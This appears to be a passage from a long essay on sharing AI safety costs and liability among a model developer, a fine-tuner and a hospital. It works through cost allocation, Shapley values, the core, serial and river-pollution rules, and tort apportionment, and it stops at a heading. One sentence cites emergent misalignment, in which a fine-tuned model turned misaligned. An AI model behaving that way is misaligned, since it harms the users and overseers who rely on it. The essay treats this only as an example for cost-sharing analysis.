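Callen (1977), in *Financial Cost Allocations*, illustrates the argument with two investments that affect each other. Depreciation is the part of an asset's cost that a firm charges to each year. In the first year it would be $178 for project A alone, $54 for project B alone and $227 for both together, which is $5 less than the sum. If A comes first, its charge is $178 and B adds $49. If B comes first, its charge is $54 and A adds $173. The firm owns both projects and earns one stream of revenue from them, so its accounts can't show which order is correct, and splitting the $227 in half would be just as easy to defend.

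Callen replies that a group can escape this by agreeing on general conditions that any fair division should meet. If only one method meets them all, the group has a reason to use it. This works for people who accept the conditions, but the resulting share still isn't a fact that someone could check, so an accountant could reject one of the conditions without being wrong about the projects.

Thomas's argument applies to only $3m of the safety programme's costs. The other $6m is separable costs, which the companies could check, at least in principle, by seeing how much they saved when one of them left.

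The companies can also test a cost driver by checking how much the cost changes when the driver does. Retesting costs $2m for four changes, or $0.5m each. If the fine-tuner made one fewer change and the bill fell by $0.5m, the rate would match the actual saving. If the bill fell by only $0.1m, because the testing staff stayed on the payroll, the other $0.4m would be a share of a fixed cost, and Thomas's objection would apply to it.

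### Allocated costs as internal prices

Biddle and Steinberg cite a 1981 survey of 123 large American companies in which more than 80 per cent charged some head-office costs to their divisions, most often to remind managers that those costs existed. In a 1968 survey, common costs averaged 7.8 per cent of sales, more than the companies' average earnings of 6.3 per cent. In six firms examined closely for the 1968 survey, a different allocation method could change which divisions appeared most profitable.

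Jerold Zimmerman asked in 1979 why sensible managers would keep allocating costs, and suggested that an allocation can be useful even if it is inaccurate. One of his examples was a university that pays a fixed fee for a long-distance telephone line. An extra call adds nothing to the fee, but it makes other callers wait, and enough extra calls will force the university to rent a second line. These costs are hard to measure, so a charge per call, calculated by dividing up the fixed fee, serves as a rough substitute and discourages the least important calls.

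Zimmerman also suggested that allocated costs work like a tax that leaves managers with less to spend on perks. This idea is weaker because, as Biddle and Steinberg point out, a manager who is worse off may take another job. Stanley Baiman added that such a tax is unrelated to the size of the cost, or even to whether a cost exists.

Later models support the idea of allocations as prices, within limits. In *Improving Performance Through Cost Allocation* (Cohen and Loeb, 1987), head office makes a product for several divisions but can't observe how hard their managers work or how much profit they could make. Charging for the product leaves both the firm and its managers better off than supplying it free, because managers order less and work harder. But Cohen and Loeb's charging scheme recovers the full cost only approximately. Theodore Groves showed in Young's volume that when divisions share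 a service such as a computer system, no scheme can both recover the exact full cost and lead every division to report honestly how much of the service it needs. *Cost Allocation Revisited* supports Zimmerman with a model of a computer facility that slows down when busy, but its scheme relies on anonymous reports from users.

The safety programme may have a resource like the telephone line. If a small team of specialists tests models for all three companies, each request delays somebody else's. Charging for each test would shorten the queue, even though no accountant could prove the price correct. But if the tests run automatically on computers with spare capacity, nobody waits, and a charge would only deter useful tests.

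### What AI companies record

Public figures on safety spending are scarce and use units that are hard to combine. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate for a single week, 13 to 20 July. Anthropic published the estimate in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, where it proposes compute allocation as a regular public measure and plans to let outside evaluators monitor it.

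The 6 per cent covers only research and development and omits salaries. According to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent nearly $10bn on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That total isn't limited to research and development, so 6 per cent of it, about $600m, is not a reliable dollar equivalent.

OpenAI's figure is closer to what activity-based costing needs. In August 2026 the company described new safeguards in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, including wider monitoring of its models' written reasoning. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that the monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the compute cost of the work it covers, and that OpenAI says it will not bill customers for this. The 20 per cent is in effect a rate for one activity,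 with the covered compute as its driver, so monitoring a $10m training run would cost about $2m.

Customers may still bear some of that cost. Computing power is limited, so a developer that uses more of it for safety has less for serving customers or improving its models. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models this choice for a regulator that wants to lower the risk of catastrophe without reducing customers' service too much. Taking compute from model improvement delays improvements in customers' service. If those improvements are valuable enough, customers lose less if the compute comes from their current service. An accountant would record the same price per hour of computing either way, but the burden on customers would differ.

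The most detailed proposal for better records is *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025). It concerns laws that apply only above a certain development cost or amount of compute, as the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 do, and it tries to stop developers from staying under the threshold through creative accounting. DeepSeek-V3's widely quoted budget of $6m, for example, left out the cost of training another model, DeepSeek-R1, whose outputs helped to train it. The paper sets out seven principles:

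- count everything the developer spends on the way to the final system, including models that it trains only to teach others;
- leave out the cost of open resources that the developer obtained for free;
- leave out work whose only purpose is to reduce risks to society;
- allow reasonable estimates;
- require an itemised report that outsiders can audit;
- set separate thresholds for cost and for compute;
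- update the rules regularly.

The itemised report would be a good starting point for activity-based costing. It would list each activity with its description, purpose, calculation and final amount. A developer that wanted to exclude its safety work would have to list that work and justify the exclusion, so the report would contain the cost pools that a shared programme needs.

Some of the principles would have to change before companies could use them to divide costs. Casper and colleagues leave out human labour, which is probably the hospital's largest safety cost, since its clinicians do the checking. They also leave out free resources, which makes sense when a regulator wants to know what a developer spent. In a shared programme, however, this would give the developer of an open-weight model no credit for safety tests that its fine-tuners rely on.

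Joint costs are harder to allocate. Training that makes a model both safer and more capable doesn't qualify for the exclusion, so all of its cost counts towards the threshold. That is a sensible way to prevent abuse, but if the same rule were used to share costs, none of the $3m training round would count as safety spending. The developer would want it to count, because calling work "safety" would help it stay below a legal threshold and, in a shared programme, would also move part of the cost to its partners. Casper and colleagues already worry about companies passing off capabilities work as safety, and cost sharing would make that more profitable.

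### Charges that discourage testing and reporting

A charge per test gives companies a reason to test less. Suppose the three companies make 1,000 test runs a year, so the charge is $4,000 per run, but an extra run adds only $500 to the programme's costs because most of the $4m is fixed. One more run by the fine-tuner would prevent $2,000 of expected harm, all of which the fine-tuner would otherwise pay for. The run is worth making because it prevents more harm than the $500 it adds in costs, but the fine-tuner won't make it if the charge is $4,000.

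Dividing the pool at the end of the year has a similar effect. If the fine-tuner cut its runs from 200 to 100 and the pool stayed at about $4m, its charge would fall from $0.80m to $0.44m. The other two companies' charges would rise by almost as much in total, and the product would be less safe.

Charging by incident is worse, because it rewards hiding incidents. Suppose the $1m for incident response covers four incidents, two of which the companies traced to the hospital. If the hospital had not reported one of them, only three would have been counted, and the hospital would have paid $0.33m instead of $0.50m. It may already be reluctant to report for fear of lawsuits, and the charge would add to that reluctance. A penalty for concealment could offset the incentive, but if audits caught only one hidden incident in five, the penalty would have to exceed $0.83m to remove a gain of $0.17m.

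A different cost driver can reduce the incentive to skip tests. The companies could agree on a minimum set of tests for every new version of the product and charge a fee for each version that covers those tests, whether or not they are run. The fee would discourage new versions, so the programme should waive it for those that fix a safety problem. Another option is to set each company's share of the costs a year ahead, based on its expected use, and charge nothing for extra tests or reports. The shares would be less accurate, and a company might understate its expected use, but no company would save money during the year by testing or reporting less.

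Harvard Business Review's *One Cost System Isn't Enough* (1988) supports keeping the two purposes apart. It accepts rough allocations in financial reports but recommends as few allocations as possible in the figures managers use to run operations. The programme would therefore send the finance departments an annual bill and give the engineers a separate figure for another test run, $500 when the facility has spare time and more when there is a queue. Incident reports should be free in any case. Liability for injuries already gives the hospital a reason to prevent errors, so the bill for incident response doesn't need to provide one.

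## The Shapley value and other axiomatic cost-sharing rules

Callen had in mind general conditions that any fair division should meet, which economists call "axioms". In 1953 the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley proved that only one rule satisfies a set of four short axioms. Under that rule each company pays its Shapley value, which is the average cost it adds across all the orders in which the companies could join.

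### Averaging over the six orders

Suppose the developer, the fine-tuner and the hospital join the $9m safety programme one at a time, and each pays whatever it adds to the bill. If the developer comes first, it pays its stand-alone cost of $6m. The fine-tuner then raises the bill to $8m and pays $2m, and the hospital raises it to $9m and pays $1m. A company pays more if it joins early, because later companies reuse work that earlier ones have paid for. There is no reason to prefer one order to another, so the Shapley value averages each company's payment over all six orders.

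| Order of joining | Developer ($m) | Fine-tuner ($m) | Hospital ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, fine-tuner, hospital | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Developer, hospital, fine-tuner | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Fine-tuner, developer, hospital | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Fine-tuner, hospital, developer | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Hospital, developer, fine-tuner | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Hospital, fine-tuner, developer | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| **Average** | **4.83** | **2.33** | **1.83** |

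In symbols, let c(S) be the cost of a programme for a group S, let |S| be the number of companies in it, and let n be the number of companies in all. Company i pays

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [c(S ∪ {i}) − c(S)],

where the sum covers every group S that leaves out company i, including the empty group. The second bracket is what i adds to the group S. The first is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. The developer adds $6m to nobody (one third of the orders), $4m to the fine-tuner (one sixth), $5m to the hospital (one sixth) and $4m to both (one third), which averages $4.83m.

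Splitting the cost of each task in the example equally among the companies that need it gives the same answer with less work. The developer pays the full $4m for its own tests, half of the $1m retest and a third of the $1m reporting system.

These charges are within $50,000 of those under the separable costs, remaining benefits method, but the two methods can differ much more when there are more participants. In the earlier case of two developers and three hospitals, the separable costs method charged each of the five $2.4m. The Shapley value charges each developer $3m and each hospital $2m, so each group pays the $6m that its own work costs.

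### The four axioms

- **Efficiency:** the charges add up to the whole bill, so φ₁ + … + φₙ = c(N), where N is the group of all the companies.
- **Symmetry:** two companies that add the same cost to every group pay the same. If c(S ∪ {i}) = c(S ∪ {j}) for every S that contains neither, then φᵢ = φⱼ.
- **Null player:** a company that adds nothing to any group pays nothing. If c(S ∪ {i}) = c(S) for every S, then φᵢ = 0.
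- **Additivity:** a company pays the same on two bills as it would on one bill that combined them, so φᵢ(c + d) = φᵢ(c) + φᵢ(d).

The argument that only one rule satisfies all four goes like this:

1. Take a single task that costs k and that only the companies in some group T need.
2. A company outside T adds nothing to the cost for any group, so by the null player axiom it pays nothing.
3. The companies in T are interchangeable, so by symmetry they pay equal amounts. By efficiency these amounts total k, and each company pays k ÷ |T|.
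4. Any table of group costs is a sum of tables for single tasks, in exactly one way. (Some of the tasks may need negative costs, but steps 2 and 3 still work.)
5. By additivity, a company's charge on the whole bill is the sum of its charges for the tasks.

The Shapley value depends heavily on additivity, the axiom that has the least to do with fairness. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, describes it as little more than a mathematical property that keeps the calculation simple. In practice, though, it prevents companies from gaining by arguing about how to group the invoices. Under separable costs, remaining benefits, by contrast, the hospital pays $1.86m if there is a single bill, but would pay $1.80m if the programme billed the test consultations and the reporting system separately from everything else.

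A stronger reply is that the Shapley value can be derived without assuming additivity. Young's *Monotonic solutions of cooperative games* (1985) replaces additivity and the null player axiom with monotonicity. For costs, monotonicity means that a company's charge must not rise if the amount it adds to each group's cost falls or stays the same. Only the Shapley value satisfies efficiency, symmetry and monotonicity together.

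Monotonicity is easier to defend to a finance director. Suppose the developer and the hospital need a new $2m system to secure the connection between them, and the fine-tuner has no use for it. The system doesn't change what the fine-tuner adds to the cost of any group, so the fine-tuner's Shapley value stays at $2.33m. Under the separable costs, remaining benefits method, its charge would rise from $2.29m to $2.36m, so it would be helping to pay for a system it doesn't need. This matters more for safety programmes than for a dam because safety programmes change every year.

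Some economists would still give up additivity. Moulin (2002), in *Axiomatic cost and surplus sharing*, calls non-additive methods a promising direction for research.

### Whether any group would leave

The core is the set of divisions under which no company or group pays more than its stand-alone cost. The Shapley charges in the scribe example are in it. Each company pays less than it would alone, and so does each pair:

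| Pair | Joint charge ($m) | Stand-alone cost ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and fine-tuner | 7.17 | 8 |
| Developer and hospital | 6.67 | 8 |
| Fine-tuner and hospital | 4.17 | 5 |

The Shapley value is in the core in this example because a company never adds more cost to a large group than to a smaller group within it. The hospital adds $3m on its own, $2m when it joins the developer, and $1m when it joins the fine-tuner or both. Cost games with this property are called concave, and Shapley proved in 1971 that their Shapley values are always in the core.

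This follows from comparing what any group, such as the developer and the fine-tuner, pays with and without the other companies. If the others are removed from any order of joining, each member of the group arrives to find fewer companies already there, so it adds at least as much to the cost as before. The members' payments would then total exactly the group's stand-alone cost, so with the others present they total that much or less. This is true in every order, so it is also true of the average.

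The guarantee fails when the cost a company adds can rise as the group grows. Suppose a developer and two fine-tuners would each spend $2m on testing alone. The developer's specialists could save either fine-tuner $1.2m, but they have time to help only one. The developer and one fine-tuner would spend $2.8m together, and all three would spend $4.8m. A fine-tuner therefore adds $0.8m if it joins the developer first, but $2m if the other fine-tuner has already taken the specialists' time. The Shapley value charges the developer $1.2m and each fine-tuner $1.8m. The developer and one fine-tuner would pay $3m between them, which is $0.2m more than they would pay if they left and tested together.

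The only division in the core charges the developer $0.8m and each fine-tuner $2m, so the developer keeps the whole saving. The fine-tuners compete for its help until neither gains anything from it. Many people would think the Shapley division fairer even though it is unstable. Serrano makes roughly this distinction, treating the core as a prediction of what free bargaining would produce and the Shapley value as a recommendation about what each party ought to get. Sometimes no division is in the core. If any two of these three companies could save $1.2m as a pair, and adding the third saved nothing more, some pair would have a reason to leave under every possible division.

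Companies that care most about keeping everyone in the arrangement can use the least core, which makes the smallest saving of any company or subgroup as large as possible. In the scribe example, it charges the developer $5m and the other two companies $2m each, so every company and every pair saves at least $1m. Under the Shapley value, two of the pairs save only $0.83m. *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (2026) prefers the least core for paying the creators whose work goes into AI-generated content, because it avoids systematically underpaying any group of them.

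Young showed that with five or more parties, no rule that always chooses from the core can also guarantee that a rise in one group's cost never lowers the charge to any of its members. The companies in a large programme therefore have to decide whether stability or a sensible response to changing costs matters more.

Bargaining can also lead to the Shapley value. Serrano describes a procedure by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell. In its simplest version, a company chosen at random proposes how to divide the $4m saving. If anyone refuses, the proposer drops out with no saving and the others bargain without it. The developer would offer the other two $1m each, because they could expect to split the $2m they can save as a pair, and would keep $2m. By the same reasoning, the fine-tuner would keep $3m when it proposed, and the hospital $2m. On average, the developer would save $1.17m, the fine-tuner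 $1.67m and the hospital $1.17m, exactly as under the Shapley value. But this result requires each company to be equally likely to propose. A dominant developer that always proposed would save $2m and pay only $4m.

### Mergers and unequal users

Under the Shapley value, unlike the proportional rule, companies can lower their combined payment by merging. If the developer and the fine-tuner merged, the merged company would have a stand-alone cost of $8m and the hospital $3m. Cooperating would save the two $2m, which they would split equally, so the merged company would pay $7.00m instead of $7.17m and the hospital $2.00m instead of $1.83m. The payments change only because the cost of the reporting system would be split between two participants instead of three.

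The $0.17m gain from merging is less than half of the $0.38m that the same merger would save if the companies divided the bill by stand-alone cost. The programme could remove this gain by still treating the two businesses as separate participants after a merger, as long as the merged company keeps separate records of which tasks each business needs.

Symmetry causes more trouble in practice. A clinic with two doctors and a medical group with thousands would pay the same share of a reporting system that both need, because each adds the same cost. Economists have developed weighted versions of the Shapley value that split a shared task in unequal proportions, for instance by number of patients. The companies then have to justify the weights, so they still have to choose a base.

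### Finding the costs and computing the shares

The formula requires the cost of every possible group, and n companies form 2ⁿ groups, counting the empty one. Three companies form 8 groups, ten form 1,024, and thirty form more than a billion. Almost none of these groups will ever run a programme. In *Statistical Cost Sharing*, Balkanski, Syed and Vassilvitskii (2017) consider this lack of cost data the main obstacle to using such rules. They studied how to set charges using only the costs of a random sample of groups. If the core isn't empty, a modest sample is enough to find charges that most groups would accept. But in general, no method can guarantee an estimate of the Shapley value within any fixed factor of the true value from such a sample, even if the costs come from overlapping tasks, as in the scribe example.

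The Shapley value can also be hard to compute. In *Cooperative Security Against Interdependent Risks*, Gopalakrishnan and Sankaranarayanan (2022) model firms that can pass contamination or malware to their business partners. A firm can pay to remove risks from its own operations, pay to check what arrives from each partner, or accept an expected penalty. Cooperating firms can skip the checks on members of their group that are already secure. They prove that this cost game is concave, so the Shapley value is in the core. But computing it exactly is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, no algorithm can do it in time polynomial in the number of firms.

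There is an easy special case. If penalties are high enough that every firm would secure itself even alone, then

charge = own security cost + ½ × cost of checking suppliers − ½ × customers' cost of checking this firm.

Suppose it costs the developer $4m to secure its own work, and the fine-tuner and the hospital $1m each. Without this work upstream, the fine-tuner would spend $1m checking the model, and the hospital $1m checking the scribe. The developer's share of the total cost is $3.5m, the fine-tuner's $1m and the hospital's $1.5m. To reach these shares, each company does its own work, then the fine-tuner pays the developer $0.5m and the hospital pays the fine-tuner $0.5m for making their checks unnecessary. The companies need contracts only with their immediate partners, which is convenient because the hospital may never deal with the developer.

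However, the model assumes that a supplier's security work can completely replace the customer's check, which is doubtful for AI because ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. The proof that the core isn't empty also assumes that firms outside a group can't see its costs or precautions. If they can, some will prefer to benefit from their partners' precautions without paying, and there may be no stable division.

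For other cases, *Pool Formation in Oceanic Games* (2025) notes that sampling gives good approximations. The programme would draw random orders of the companies, work out how much each company adds to the cost in each order, and average the results. In the scribe example, 100 random orders would typically put the developer's charge within about $90,000 of the exact figure, and 10,000 orders within about $9,000. Banks face a similar calculation when they allocate risk, and *Sharpening Shapley Allocation* (2025) studies random simulation as a way to do it. Sampling reduces the arithmetic, but someone still has to estimate the cost for each group of companies that comes up in the sample.

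A complete list of tasks avoids both problems. A programme with thirty companies and 200 tasks would need 200 divisions instead of a billion cost estimates. The companies would instead argue about who needs each task. If the hospital persuaded the others that it had no use for the shared test consultations, its charge would fall by $0.5m and the fine-tuner's would rise by the same amount. The programme could discourage such claims by giving the results only to companies that pay for them, though withholding safety information has obvious drawbacks.

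### Charging in layers

Stephen Littlechild and Guillermo Owen found another special case in 1973, when they studied how airports should charge for runways. Larger aircraft need longer runways. All users share the cost of the length that the smallest aircraft needs, all but the smallest share the cost of the next stretch, and so on, until the largest pay alone for the last stretch. The resulting landing charges are the Shapley value.

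The same rule would suit products that need different levels of testing on one model. Suppose an office assistant needs $3m of basic tests, a medical scribe needs those and $2m of medical tests, and a system that recommends doses needs all of those and another $4m of tests. The assistant's share is $1m, the scribe's is $2m and the dosing system's is $6m. The calculation works only because each product needs every test that the less demanding ones need. It doesn't fit the three companies in the scribe programme, because the developer and the hospital each need work that the other doesn't.

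Serial cost sharing extends the idea of layers to companies that use different amounts of one service. *Average Cost Pricing Versus Serial Cost-Sharing* (Moulin and Shenker, 1994) compares it with charging everyone the average cost per unit. Suppose three companies need q₁, q₂ and q₃ test runs, from fewest to most, and C(q) is the cost of q runs.

1. The smallest user pays a third of what the runs would cost if all three wanted only q₁: C(3q₁) ÷ 3.
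2. The middle user pays that amount plus half of the extra cost if the two larger users wanted q₂: [C(q₁ + 2q₂) − C(3q₁)] ÷ 2.
3. The largest user pays what the middle user pays plus all the remaining cost.

In the earlier testing example, the hospital used 100 runs, the fine-tuner 200 and the developer 700, at a total cost of $4m. The result depends on how cost grows with use. Cost might rise with the square of the number of runs because skilled testers are scarce, or there might be a fixed cost of $3.5m plus $500 for each run.

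| Rule | How cost grows | Developer ($m) | Fine-tuner ($m) | Hospital ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | Either way | 2.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Shapley value | With the square of use | 2.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Serial | With the square of use | 3.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Shapley value or serial | Mostly fixed | 1.52 | 1.27 | 1.22 |

Serial cost sharing protects small users from the demands of large ones. If the developer doubled its runs and testers were scarce, the hospital's charge would rise from $0.40m to $0.68m under average cost but stay at $0.12m under the serial rule. But when most of the cost is fixed, small users pay nearly as much as large ones under the serial rule, and the hospital might reasonably object to paying $1.22m for a tenth of the runs.

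The serial rule has an advantage in that case too. Charging the average of $4,000 a run discouraged companies from running tests that each added only $500 to the programme's costs. Under the serial rule, one more run adds exactly $500 to a company's bill, and the programme still recovers its full $4m.

### River rules for a chain of companies

The rules so far don't account for the tendency of faults to travel downstream. Economists have studied a similar problem in polluted rivers, where towns or countries along the water share the cost of cleaning it. In 2007 Debing Ni and Yuntong Wang proposed two rules. Under local responsibility sharing, each town pays to clean its own stretch. Under upstream equal sharing, a town and all those upstream of it split the cost of its stretch equally, because any of them may have caused the pollution. *Sharing a polluted river network* (Dong, Ni and Wang,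 2012) extended both rules to rivers with tributaries and added a third, downstream equal sharing. Under this rule, a town and all those downstream of it split the cost of its stretch equally, because they all benefit from cleaner water.

In a safety programme, the model, the fine-tuned product and its deployment can be treated as three stretches of a river. Assigning each task to the layer where the work takes place divides the $9m into $4m for the model, $2m for fine-tuning (including the retest) and $3m for deployment (including the test consultations and the reporting system).

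| Rule | Developer ($m) | Fine-tuner ($m) | Hospital ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local responsibility | 4.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| Upstream equal sharing | 6.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Upstream recursive equal sharing | 5.75 | 1.75 | 1.50 |
| Downstream equal sharing | 1.33 | 2.33 | 5.33 |

Under upstream equal sharing, for example, the developer pays all of the model layer, half of the fine-tuning layer and a third of the deployment layer.

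Ni and Wang's two rules differ on the "no blind costs" axiom, under which a party pays nothing if its own stretch costs nothing to clean. Local responsibility is the only rule that satisfies this axiom together with efficiency and additivity. Upstream equal sharing replaces the axiom mainly with two conditions, that all the parties upstream of a cost share it equally and that nobody pays towards costs further upstream than its own stretch.

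Emergent misalignment is a good test of which axiom is right for AI. GPT-4o seemed aligned until researchers fine-tuned it on flawed code. Under "no blind costs", its developer would owe nothing towards repairing the fine-tuned version, however susceptible the original model was. *Collusion in the polluted river problem* (Álvarez-Mozos, van den Brink and Jané-Ballarín, 2026) similarly notes that the top of a river may be clean either because nobody there pollutes or because all the pollution has moved downstream.

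But upstream equal sharing can shift too much of the cost upstream. Dong and colleagues calculated its effect on Baiyangdian Lake in northern China, where work at the lake itself cost $56m. The rule assigns $52m to the 13 places upstream and $4m to the lake, although about half of the pollution came from people living in and around the lake. The equal split is based on the assumption that nobody can tell who contributed what. Where tests can show that a fault came from the fine-tuner's data, an equal split ignores that evidence.

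The recursive rule of Álvarez-Mozos and colleagues is a compromise. In a simple chain, the company at each layer pays half of the cost that reaches it and passes the rest to its supplier, except the developer, which pays everything that reaches it. The hospital pays $1.5m of the $3m deployment cost and passes the other $1.5m to the fine-tuner, which pays half of that and half of its own layer's $2m. Distant suppliers therefore pay less for a given problem than close ones.

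The paper also lets the split vary with α, the ratio of what a developer with no costs of its own pays to what its immediate customer pays. Setting α = 0 gives local responsibility, α = 1 gives the recursive rule, and a very large α puts everything on the developer. In the scribe example, the developer would pay no more than its stand-alone cost as long as α was below about 1.2. Negotiators could therefore focus on a single number, though the axioms don't determine what it should be.

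The recursive rule also stops companies from lowering their joint bill through some mergers. If the developer and the fine-tuner merged, their joint bill would fall from $8m to $7.5m under upstream equal sharing but would stay at $7.5m under the recursive rule. This protection applies only when the merging companies include everyone upstream of some point. If the hospital bought the fine-tuner, the recursive rule would cut their joint bill from $3.25m to $2.5m and raise the developer's to $6.5m, more than it would pay alone. Under local responsibility, neither merger would change the merging companies' joint bill.

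Dong and colleagues prove that all three of the rules they study are Shapley values and that each lies in the core. This does not guarantee that every company would accept its share, because each rule belongs to a different cost game, and these games define a group's cost by what it is responsible for, not by what it would actually spend alone. Under downstream equal sharing, the hospital's stand-alone cost is the whole $9m, because in this game it is responsible for everything upstream. The hospital could instead spend $3m on its own programme, so it would refuse to pay $5.33m. The other three rows of the table happen to be in the core of the real cost game.

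The river rules also do not cover loops. If a hospital's corrections to draft notes become training data for the next model, the hospital is upstream of the developer as well as downstream. A programme would then have to treat the data supply as a separate chain with its own costs.

### Uses in AI and software security

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a case of using the Shapley value, or the airport, serial or river rules, to divide safety costs among the companies in an AI value chain. The closest applications divide credit or security work.

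In *Incentive-Based Software Security*, Rass and Pinzger (2023) propose using the Shapley value to set bonuses for programmers who make a product safer. A risk assessment lists threats and the checks that would show each one is under control. The value of a group of programmers is the fraction of those checks that its members' code satisfies, and records in the code repository show who did what. The method would carry over to safety work that ends in a pass-or-fail test. But it counts every check equally, so preventing a fatal overdose could earn no more than fixing a minor leak unless the programme weighted the checks.

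*Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) divides credit among AI agents that work on a task together. It subtracts each agent's running cost before calculating the Shapley value, so that an expensive agent doesn't get full credit for good work. It also proposes predicting these values to decide which agents to call. A computer can easily try many combinations of agents, but a developer and a hospital can't run their safety programme eight times to find out what each combination costs.

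Gopalakrishnan and Sankaranarayanan's model is closer to the problem of dividing safety costs because it concerns firms that share the cost of protecting one another. They tried to find workable divisions for real alliances among food manufacturers between 2006 and 2020, but had to simulate the costs. A trial in AI would also lack cost data unless the companies kept itemised records like those Casper and colleagues propose, and also noted which companies use the result of each task.

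## Shapley shares applied to liability

The Shapley value can divide damages as well as safety costs, so courts could use it as a formula for settling contribution claims. In *How to share joint liability*, Dehez and Ferey (2013) start from "potential damage", the harm that each group of wrongdoers would have caused if everyone else had behaved properly. Each wrongdoer then pays its Shapley value, the average harm that its fault adds.

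### A $12m harm with three faults

Imagine that a developer releases a medical model with a hidden flaw, a fine-tuner weakens the model's safeguards while turning it into a scribe for clinical notes, and a hospital skips its review of the notes. The scribe's errors cause $12m of harm across many patients. The invented figures below show the harm that would have occurred if some of the companies had been at fault and the rest had taken reasonable care.

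| Companies at fault | Harm ($m) |
|---|---|
| Developer | 0 |
| Fine-tuner | 0 |
| Hospital | 2 |
| Developer and fine-tuner | 6 |
| Developer and hospital | 4 |
| Fine-tuner and hospital | 2 |
| All three | 12 |

The hospital's $2m comes from ordinary mistakes that a reviewer would have caught. Another $6m comes from errors that required both the flaw and the weakened safeguards, and that no reviewer would have noticed. Errors that required both the flaw and the missing review account for $2m, and errors that required all three faults account for the last $2m.

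The harm would have been $10m lower without the developer's fault, $8m lower without the fine-tuner's, and $6m lower without the hospital's. These amounts add up to $24m, twice the actual loss, because an injury with two necessary causes appears in two of them and an injury with three appears in all three.

The Shapley value counts each injury once and divides its cost equally among the companies whose faults were needed to cause it. The developer pays half of the $6m it shares with the fine-tuner, half of the $2m it shares with the hospital, and a third of the $2m all three share, for a total of $4.67m. The fine-tuner and the hospital pay $3.67m each.

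Dehez and Ferey call a division an "acceptable judgment" if no group of wrongdoers can object to it. Every group must pay at least the harm it would have caused alone, and no more than the harm it added to what the others would have caused. Together, these divisions form the core of the game. When costs are shared instead of harm, the stand-alone amount is the most a group can be charged. In the liability case, the hospital must pay at least $2m and no more than $6m, because the other two would have caused $6m of harm without it.

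| Rule | Developer ($m) | Fine-tuner ($m) | Hospital ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 4.67 | 3.67 | 3.67 |
| Avoidable harm (10, 8 and 6), scaled down | 5.00 | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| Percentage of fault (30, 50 and 20) | 3.60 | 6.00 | 2.40 |
| Shapley value weighted by fault | 4.05 | 4.75 | 3.20 |
| Revenue (90, 6 and 4 per cent) | 10.80 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| *Acceptable range* | *0 to 10* | *0 to 8* | *2 to 6* |

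Only the revenue rule gives an unacceptable result, because the developer pays more than the harm its flaw added and the hospital pays less than the harm it would have caused alone.

The acceptable ranges are wide because causation settles only that the hospital owes the first $2m. The other $10m took more than one fault to cause. Splitting that $10m equally is a reasonable default if the companies differ only in their causal roles. A court that thinks some behaved worse than others can use a weighted Shapley value, which splits each jointly caused part in proportion to misconduct. With weights of 30, 50 and 20, for example, the developer and the fine-tuner split their $6m in the ratio 3 to 5.

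In cases like this one, where each fault makes the others more harmful, every set of weights produces an acceptable judgment and every acceptable judgment corresponds to some set of weights. The method therefore rules out some divisions but gives a court no basis for choosing among the rest. It still makes the court's reasoning easier to check, because anyone can work back from the final shares to the weights they imply.

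### Harm that builds up in sequence

Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, apply the idea to cases where one wrongdoer causes an injury and later ones make it worse. They call these "sequential liability games". None of the later harm would have happened without the earlier faults, so a court needs to know only how much harm each wrongdoer added. If three wrongdoers add d₁, d₂ and d₃ in turn, their Shapley shares are:

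- first: d₁ + d₂ ÷ 2 + d₃ ÷ 3
- second: d₂ ÷ 2 + d₃ ÷ 3
- third: d₃ ÷ 3

Suppose a flaw in a developer's model exposes patients' records and causes $3m of harm. The fine-tuner ignores a warning about the flaw for a week, which adds $3m, and the hospital then fails to tell its patients, which adds another $3m. The Shapley value splits each $3m equally among the parties whose faults contributed to it, so none of them pays for harm that occurred before its own fault. The developer pays $5.5m, the fine-tuner $2.5m and the hospital $1m.

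An English court used the weighted version of this rule, apparently without knowing it, in *Webb v Barclays Bank* (2001). Mrs Webb, whose leg was already weak from polio, tripped on the bank's badly maintained forecourt. Doctors then negligently advised her to have the leg amputated. The court valued the harm from the fall at £53,945 and the harm from the amputation at £112,008. It made the bank pay for all the harm from the fall and 25 per cent of the harm from the amputation, a total of £81,947. The hospital trust had to pay the remaining 75 per cent for the amputation, which was £84,006.

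If the court had simply applied 25 and 75 per cent to the whole loss, the trust would have owed £124,465, which is more than all the harm its doctors contributed to. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* warns against this kind of one-step division and recommends two steps:

1. Divide the harm by causation into parts, according to which wrongdoers caused each part.
2. Divide each part among those wrongdoers by their percentages of responsibility.

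In one of the Restatement's examples, a careless driver hits a guardrail, and the car door opens because its latch is defective, throwing out a passenger. The jury first estimates the injuries the passenger would have suffered if the door had stayed shut, and the driver alone pays for those. The driver and the car's manufacturer then split the cost of the additional injuries in proportion to their responsibility. Ferey and Dehez show that this procedure gives exactly the weighted Shapley value.

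A company's place in the AI value chain may not match its place in such a sequence. A developer's flaw comes first in time but may hurt nobody until a hospital uses the product. If harm occurs only when all three faults are present, d₁ and d₂ are zero, and each company's unweighted share of a $12m loss is $4m.

### When either fault would have been enough

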